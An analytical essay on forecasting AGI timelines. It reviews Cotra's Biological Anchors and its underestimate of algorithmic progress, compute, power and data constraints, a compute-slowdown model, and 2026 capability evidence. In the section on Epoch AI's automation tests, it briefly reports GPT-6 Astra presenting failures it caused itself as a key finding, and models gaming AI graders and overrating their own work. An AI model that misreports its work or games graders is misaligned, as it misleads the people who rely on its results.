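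Muehlhauser did see a weaker version of the pattern, in which the median date across the published forecasts had moved later by about one year each year, staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspected that people give such dates when they have no idea, because a date less than ten years away sounds reckless without a clear path, and one more than fifty years away sounds overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. In the survey he trusted most, Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2024 and 50% by 2050.

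Since then, AI forecasts have moved to earlier dates, which fusion forecasts have rarely done. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

### How Biological Anchors worked

The most influential attempt to forecast advanced AI by calculation rather than intuition was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. It forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. This is a stricter test than AGI in one way, because the AI has to change the economy, but reviewers usually treat the two as the same.

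The method compares the computation needed to train such an AI using 2020 algorithms with the effective compute available to the largest training project each year. The forecast date is when the available compute reaches the amount needed.

Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, called "anchors". One started from the amount of computation a human brain does. Another added up the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She also varied how far ahead the AI would need to plan, from seconds to years, since learning long tasks should take more computation. She then weighted the guesses and combined them into one probability distribution.

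For the second quantity, she forecast how fast spending would grow, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Multiplying these gives the growth in effective compute. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review by the blogger Scott Alexander.

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the forecast depends on growth in effective compute. Suppose the requirement is a trillion (10¹²) times the compute of the largest training run of 2020. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, reaching that level takes 12 / log₁₀ *g* years. That is about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. In Cotra's actual model, growth slowed as spending reached its limits, so her median was later than this calculation suggests.

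### The number that was wrong

Those two growth rates appear in Alexander's follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He reports an analysis by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast of 3.6 and the measured 10.7, on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, or threefold. The physical computation used in the largest training runs also grew somewhat faster than expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

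Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components. Her main source was a study of programs that classify photographs. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best such program of 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year.

She then deliberately assumed slower progress than that. She reasoned that researchers could not aim directly at transformative AI as they can at a narrow test with a clear score, and that it might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. This allowance for obstacles, much like the one Tomasik recommends, made her forecast less accurate and explains about a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from the study itself, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later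 research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks.

The biological guesses, which critics had mocked, mattered much less than the errors about growth. According to Alexander, the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel, and using only the most plausible one hardly changes the forecast date. The errors about growth were all in the same direction, so they added up.

Some critics came close to spotting the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model, though elaborate, rested on one or two numbers, and mentioned in passing that its forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and objected that using single values for uncertain growth rates made the model overconfident. Yudkowsky expected some new paradigm to make the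 calculation irrelevant, but this hadn't happened by 2026. He was right that AI would probably come sooner than 2050, though progress sped up for a different reason than he expected.

The review shows that Cotra's inputs were wrong and that her own method gives an earlier date with better ones. Her forecast of 2052 could still prove right, since transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026. But Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and in March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts about software already looked "much too conservative".

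### What the corrected model predicts

Davidson's 2023 model builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox's recalculation, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), moves that date to about 2030.

Alexander describes this as the result of putting in Epoch AI's growth figures, but those account for only about half of the change. Crox also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation, from Davidson's 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². Davidson had assumed that an AI able to do 100% of tasks needs about a million times as much effective compute as one that can do 1%. Crox judged that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and worked upwards from there.

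| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox calls the second change "more debatable" and admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. The headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and around 2035. The most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has not come true, and without it the average is about 2031.

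The measured growth rate is uncertain too. Crox uses twelvefold growth a year, not 10.7-fold. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland guesses that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improves 6.3-fold, or about 28-fold combined. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an *existing* level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That figure doesn't belong in Davidson's model, because copying an ability is easier than reaching it first, but it shows that the estimated rate depends heavily on what is measured.

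A forecaster who knows that a model has left something out still doesn't know whether to move the date earlier or later. Bhabha's forecast left out turbulence and was far too early, while Cotra's was probably too late, having left out most of the progress in algorithms.

### Does AI have the problems that made fusion late?

Whether AI faces a delay like fusion's depends on whether it shares the causes. Fusion researchers learned slowly because each big question needed a new machine. Europe began planning its largest tokamak, JET, in the early 1970s, switched it on in 1983 and reached its record output in 1997. An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model in hours or days, and a large training run takes months. If the idea fails, the same chips can test another one. This faster testing is probably the biggest difference between the two fields, though the difference is smaller for ideas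 that show their value only at full scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

AI also earns money while it is still being developed. A fusion reactor that produces 90% of the energy it uses is worthless as a power station, but a model that can do some of a programmer's work is valuable. Muehlhauser cites Stuart Russell's observation that once AI became good enough to sell, even small improvements were worth large sums, which paid for more research. Fusion has never had sales to fund its research, and for most of its history it depended on governments whose support kept changing.

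Fusion researchers had no theory that could predict how a new machine would perform, so they fitted curves to results from older machines and extrapolated. The early curve was encouraging until 1980, when they started heating the plasma in a new way and the curve stopped predicting performance accurately. AI developers also rely on fitted curves, called scaling laws, to predict how much a bigger model will improve. These have mostly held so far, but nobody has a theory showing that they must continue to, or that the improvements they predict will add up to every ability a person has.

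The comparison with driverless cars is closer for work where rare mistakes do serious harm. A company can use an AI that writes mediocre first drafts, but it can't put an AI in charge of payroll until it has good evidence about the AI's rare failures, and that evidence takes time to collect.

Trials could also become slow again for long tasks. If the only way to learn whether an AI can run a two-year project is to let it run one, each test takes two years, however fast the chips are. Alexander doubts that this matters much, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. He adds that employees of AI companies may not stay much longer than a year, yet the companies still manage.

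## How long a delay could shortages of chips, power or data cause?

Cotra's forecast gave too late a date because effective compute grew faster than she expected. Many forecasts of early AGI now assume that this growth will continue, so if a shortage slowed it, their dates would be too early. There are enough figures on chips, electricity and data to estimate the delay roughly.

AI companies need computing power to train larger models on more data, which has reliably made the models better. They also need it to test new ideas and to run finished models for customers. Erdil's long timeline depends partly on how much computing power AI workers would need.

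The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Companies linked more chips together, trained for longer and bought better chips. Their training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, so each year a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

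### Money, chips and electricity

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic can't sustain that rate for long, because after three more years it would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year, and the capital spending of the entire AI industry is only now approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that for scaling to continue, the whole buildout would have to speed up, which would require dramatic changes in the economy.

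The leading developers can grow for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's AI computing power, most of which probably goes to other uses. But if a company with 5% of the world's AI chips doubled its share every year, it would own all of them in a little over four years.

After that it could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and demand still exceeds supply. Chip supply increasingly depends on memory factories as well as processor factories. An AI processor sits idle unless it receives data quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of fast "high-bandwidth memory" beside it. Epoch AI's *HBM is becoming the dominant cost in frontier AI chips* (2026) estimates that this memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early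 2024 and late 2025.

The chips also need data centres with enough power to run them. One of the largest, Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost around $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly enough for a million American homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

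Bigger sites take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two examples. xAI finished its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 chips in 122 days, though one to two years is more typical for that size. Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years from plan to completion. When construction takes that long, investors must commit money to the next site before they know whether the last one paid off, and some will hesitate. The ten-month doubling continued into 2026, so longer construction times had not yet slowed the record-setters.

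A Stanford course page gives much lower annual growth rates: 45% for chip production, 35% for network speed and 15% for the electricity available to AI data centres. It assumes that supply can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, so electricity would limit AI to 15% growth a year. This is probably too pessimistic, because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. The 15% figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the largest data centres, which more than doubles each year.

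### Running out of text

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens. The forecast that this text will run out between 2026 and 2032 is based on that estimate.

A training run that used all 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, or 54 times as many as Grok 4. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers get the most from a given amount of computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on *D* tokens would then have *D*/20 parameters, and training it would take 6 × *D*/20 × *D* = 0.3*D*² operations. If the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, they would reach this size about two and a half years after Grok 4,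 which came out in July 2025, so the shortage would arrive around the beginning of 2028.

Developers could still train on the same text several times, though a model learns less from each repetition. If repeated text were as useful as new text, four passes would allow a run 16 times as large, because computation grows with the square of the amount of text. Developers could also have models write new text to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting tasks and getting a score, so developers need good tasks and reliable scoring more than text.

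### When the chips have to wait for each other

A training run consists of many steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, the chips combine their results, and the software adjusts the model. More chips can shorten a step, but the steps must happen in order, and within each step the data must pass through the model's layers one after another. Every exchange between chips also takes a little time, however many chips there are.

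Invented numbers can show why that might matter. Suppose each step requires 400 exchanges, each taking at least 50 millionths of a second. A step then takes at least 0.02 seconds. Ten million steps would take at least 2.3 days, which is manageable, but a billion would take at least 231 days. Under the same rule of thumb, a run with 100 times as many steps, and so 100 times as much text, needs 10,000 times as much computation. If computation per run grows fivefold a year, companies would reach that point in nearly six years.

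They can postpone it by putting more text into each step, but beyond some batch size the model learns little from the extra text that it doesn't learn from the rest of the batch. They can also buy faster networks, but Stanford's figure of 35% a year is for bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, and more bandwidth does little to shorten the delay before a message arrives.

### A model of slower growth

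Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon. They started from the trends between 2019 and 2025, when the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months and the computing power used for AI research and development grew at a steady exponential rate. To estimate the computing trend, they reconstructed OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and partly guessed which chips the company used.

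Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

The second describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better ones by running experiments, which use experimental compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ > 0 measures how much extra experiments help, and β > 0 measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

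The rest is a short derivation. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the growth rate of *C* plus the growth rate of *A*. Write γ for the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If the top of that fraction grows faster than the bottom, algorithms improve faster and faster, which makes the bottom catch up. If the bottom grows faster, algorithmic progress slows until the top catches up. Either way the two settle at the same growth rate, which happens when β × growth of *A* = λ × growth of *E*. So in the long run:

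growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

While compute grows as quickly as it has been growing, half of the adjustment takes only months. Finally, suppose that companies keep splitting their computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as the total, and:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

The time horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. γ is constant only if *F* is a power law, meaning that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. If *F* remains a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon will stay a fixed multiple of the growth rate of total compute, so halving the growth of compute will halve the growth of the time horizon. Past data give this multiple, so a forecaster doesn't need to know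 γ, λ or β separately.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. If researchers' ideas also matter, more researchers, or cleverer ones, could make up for missing chips. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, using figures for OpenAI that give labour about two-thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by 45%, but the effect is that large only because OpenAI's staff grew just 1.6-fold a year. AI systems that did the research themselves could multiply much faster, a possibility the model deliberately leaves out.

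### The check on Llama and Qwen

Under the model, if developers keep algorithms fixed and vary only training compute, a graph of the time horizon against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that its developer trained in nearly the same way.

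The researchers tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from the models' scores on standard tests. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test. Computation explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest. After the researchers corrected for this, the straight line explained 95% of the variation, with γ at about 0.45. So doubling training compute and changing nothing else makes the time horizon about 37% longer.

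This is reasonable support for the straight line over about four orders of magnitude of computation, but weak support for the rest of the model, because it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and, as Whitfill and colleagues say, two families are not decisive. Some of the bend also remained after the correction. When they allowed for the remaining bend, computation explained 97% of the variation and the projected delays became much longer.

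They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the threefold yearly progress that beat Cotra's forecast, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Seven years late

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future computing power on OpenAI's own spending forecast, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The researchers assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

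On those assumptions, AI completes month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only about two years, or seven with the bend included.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working month (about 167 hours) takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. In the projection, the month-long milestone is delayed two years more than the week-long one, so the same doublings take about three years. Delays are also longer for an 80% time horizon than for a 50% one. The 80% horizon is shorter for the same model, so it reaches any given length later and more of its growth happens in the slow years.

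None of these milestones is AGI, but the model can show how severe a shortage has to be before it costs decades.

### What it would take to lose twenty years

Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 10 hours and the goal is 167 hours. Reaching it requires a 16.7-fold increase, or about four doublings, which take 28 months at seven months each. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and all four take 56, so the delay is 28 months.

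If a milestone is *T* away on the old trend and growth slows to a fraction *s* of its old rate, the milestone takes *T*/*s* to reach, so the delay is *T* × (1/*s* − 1). For a milestone 28 months away to be delayed by 20 years, or 240 months, *s* has to be 28/268, which is about 10%. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, its growth would have to slow to a factor of 5^0.104 a year, or about 18%. The slowdown would have to start at once and last for more than 22 years.

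The limits described above are much milder. If companies could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, their computing power would still grow with supply, at 2.5-fold a year. That is 57% of the old growth rate, and the delay would be less than two years. If spending also stayed flat permanently, chips would still improve, and each year a dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. Growth would then be about 22% of the old rate, and AI would become able to do month-long tasks about eight years late.

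The same calculation gives much longer delays for a more distant target:

| Length of task | Time needed on the old trend | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay if spending freezes | Yearly compute growth that would cost 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.3 years | 2 years | 8 years | 18% |
| One working year | 4.5 years | 3 years | 16 years | 34% |
| Ten working years | 6.4 years | 5 years | 22 years | 48% |

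A shortage could therefore delay AGI by two decades without being absurdly severe, if AGI requires an AI to do ten-year projects on its own and the industry stops increasing its spending now. If Alexander is right about how easily long projects can be split up, that target is too demanding. The assumed starting growth rate of fivefold a year may also overstate the delay from a spending freeze. In OpenAI's data, total research compute grew at about the same rate as the time horizon, or 3.3-fold a year. Using that figure shortens the delays from a freeze by about a third.

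All these delays assume that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. If researchers could keep improving algorithms 3.5-fold a year regardless of chip supply, the time horizon would still grow at 44% of its old rate even if training compute stopped growing, and month-long tasks would come about three years late. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, progress would slow towards zero if compute stopped growing, because each new idea would be harder to find and researchers couldn't run more experiments to find it.

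The main disagreement about how much shortages matter is over whether researchers short of chips would still find better algorithms, and there is little evidence on this. The transformer gives some support to each side. Researchers at Google invented it without an enormous computer, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its advantage appears only at large scale, so a company short of chips might have passed it over.

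### What happened in 2026

The time horizon grew faster than Whitfill and colleagues' trend. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months before (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, the record was about 16 hours.

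A working month is just under four doublings from the 12 hours estimated for February 2026. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in the spring of 2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, the four-year delay at 50% reliability mostly disappears, because AI will pass the milestone before the shortage begins. The shortage could still delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

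Growth in time horizons had sped up before 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024. It also finds that scores on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many tests, have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

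The time horizon began to grow faster without a comparable jump in the growth of training compute, so the two are less closely linked than the proportionality result suggests. A new training method caused the faster growth. If a method stopped working, progress could slow even with plenty of chips.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph looks much less dramatic at 80%. He also thinks much of the recent improvement came from giving models tools such as code checkers, and so is weak evidence of what more computing power would do.

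Figures from real work partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed, by themselves, research tasks that would take its staff two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. So in October the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own research was still only about three hours, a fraction of what METR's tests showed in the spring. But it was growing quickly. By October the agents completed 35% of tasks that would take staff four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long.

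### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure it had kept private for years. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text before developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

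In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more specific version, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, on chips it had not been able to use well for pretraining. If so, the steep fall comes from OpenAI catching up, and will end when the backlog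 does. That fits the timing, though gw presents it only as a baseline for judging other explanations.

The data may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, since the test set was small.

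Even if the fall in loss is real, loss leaves out half of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with an internal version of Epoch AI's index, in figures that appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report:

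| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 were far more capable than GPT-4o although their loss was nearly the same, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable. In 2026, loss started falling much faster, but the broad capability indices stayed on their existing trends. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls is therefore not a sevenfold change in progress towards AGI. METR's researchers suggested in December that loss and capability diverge because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but they call this a hypothesis.

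The years before the jump tell us as much about delay as the jump itself. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was hardly better at predicting text, so OpenAI had run into an obstacle in pretraining, the method behind most of its earlier progress. Its models kept improving because the company found another way to use its computing power, in reinforcement learning and reasoning, and it later overcame the pretraining obstacle too. A forecaster in 2025 who looked only at pretraining could easily have predicted a long stall.

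The jump is much weaker evidence about the limits that may arrive around 2028 and after. Better methods don't add power stations or memory factories, and a company that gets more from each chip will still want more chips. Companies also can't keep reducing loss forever, since some text is unpredictable, and OpenAI doesn't know how close its models are to the lowest possible loss.

However, supply did not yet limit most of the models released in 2026. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. Grok 4 had used at least five times as many the year before.

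## Which abilities might current methods fail to reach?

More chips will bring AGI closer only if the methods that run on them can produce the abilities AI still lacks. In a March 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people whether adding computing power and data to current approaches would lead to AGI. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of respondents were academics, The Decoder reported, and the accompanying report listed long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events among the abilities AI lacked.

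These opinions predate all the results below. Someone could also answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030, if they thought a new approach would be found soon.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Alex Kantrowitz in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026) that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, though scaling up existing ideas might be enough. He suggested continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as candidates. A month later he added consistency and creativity and put AGI five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. By October he expected it within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). So he thinks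 important ideas are probably missing, but doesn't expect finding them to take decades.

### Getting easy things right every time

Models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if someone words the question in a certain way. In Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis argues that human experts don't usually fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field.

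Reinforcement learning may be badly suited to removing a model's last few mistakes. In one common method, the model attempts the same question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing. This happens more often as mistakes become rarer, so training has fewer chances to correct them. With eight attempts, the chance is less than 1% (2 × 0.5⁸) on a question the model gets right half the time, and about 92% on one it gets right 99% of the time.

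*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency with new questions that test each ability involved in silly AI mistakes people had posted on social media. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a photo that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that people find easy and that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.

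The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average, each of the five got all the variants in a family right across repeated tries for only 86% of the 136 families, and so made at least one mistake in about 19 of them.

The same five models succeeded in every family when they had several chances, so they mostly had the ability but used it inconsistently. With several chances, weaker models also succeeded in nearly every family, but the least consistent was reliable in only 18.6% of families, compared with 92.4% for the best. This suggests that ordinary improvements in models make them much more consistent. Google says in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months.

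The exam makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already answered wrongly. Google is also asking the public for more questions that models get wrong, so future versions will contain failures no matter how rare they become. Even so, 92.4% is far below the reliability needed to leave an AI in charge of payroll.

### Seeing what is in a picture

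Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

That would make sense if models lose the relevant detail before they start reasoning. The software first turns a picture into lists of numbers. If those numbers don't record which mugs are steaming, longer reasoning can't recover the information. More training of the usual kind may not help much either, because models learn about pictures partly from captions, and people seldom mention obvious details in captions.

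Some apparent failures of perception are caused by faults in the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of seeing, found in trials of its questions that many failures came from wording that didn't specify the task clearly. The paper describes rewriting those questions until independent annotators gave consistent answers, and discarding any that needed specialist knowledge. But the questions were also selected to be hard for current models, so the test has the same bias as Google's.

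If language models lack an internal model of the world, as LeCun believes, that would explain why AI struggles with things that people do effortlessly, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. But controlling robots requires seeing quite well, and models have quickly improved at it. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic demonstrations in which Claude Fable 5.2 controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On the test with the simulated two-armed robot, the model worked from camera images and beat most AI systems that engineers had built specifically for robots. Anthropic says these skills extend to tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. So a general method has produced at least some of the perception that sceptics thought it would miss.

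### Judgement in open-ended work

Many jobs don't have a right answer that someone can look up. A worker has to decide what is worth doing, notice when a result looks wrong, and know when the work is good enough.

Epoch AI's researchers tested six leading models on 11 tasks from the organization's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

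In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics to copy.

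In November, Epoch AI published results for six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of test scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

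If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points from one version to the next while OpenAI's gained none. Judgement can therefore improve quickly, but it doesn't automatically improve when a company releases a better model.

Developers may find judgement hard to train because no automatic test can check, for example, whether a chart is clear. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers are tempted to use another AI as the grader, and the model then learns to produce whatever that grader scores highly. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at getting high scores from a grader, and that the results may not match what the user wanted. Hong also found that models rated their own output above better work by people. A grader with that bias would reinforce worse work.

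AI performance on freelance projects is also low but improving rapidly. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's work on real projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's. When the index began, the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that increase may come from better software around the model rather than from the model itself.

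Hassabis sets an even higher standard, coming up with the right question or hypothesis, which he thinks is much harder than solving a conjecture. AI's success with famous open problems in mathematics is weak evidence that it can do this, because people had already decided those problems were worth solving. Mollick offers a small example on the other side. He asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could show his readers, and it made a video with a twist ending that he thought showed creativity and judgement. But making a good video is very different from choosing a good research programme.

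### Making plans within plans

People plan at several levels, which is called hierarchical planning. Someone going to Japan chooses a month, then a flight, then a train to the airport, without first working out every footstep. LeCun doubts that language models can plan this way, and Hassabis says that today's systems plan well only over short periods.

Long plans are hard to learn from a single score at the end. Suppose a task has ten stages, and a model gets through each one half the time. It will finish about once in 1,024 attempts, and when it fails, the score won't be enough to tell which stage went wrong. If each stage were scored separately, about half the attempts at each stage would count as successes. But somebody would first have to divide the task into sensible stages, which is the ability the model is supposed to learn.

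Epoch AI has tested long-term planning with *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which players gradually build a deck of cards, so a bad early choice can lose the game much later. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of games on the basic setting. GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

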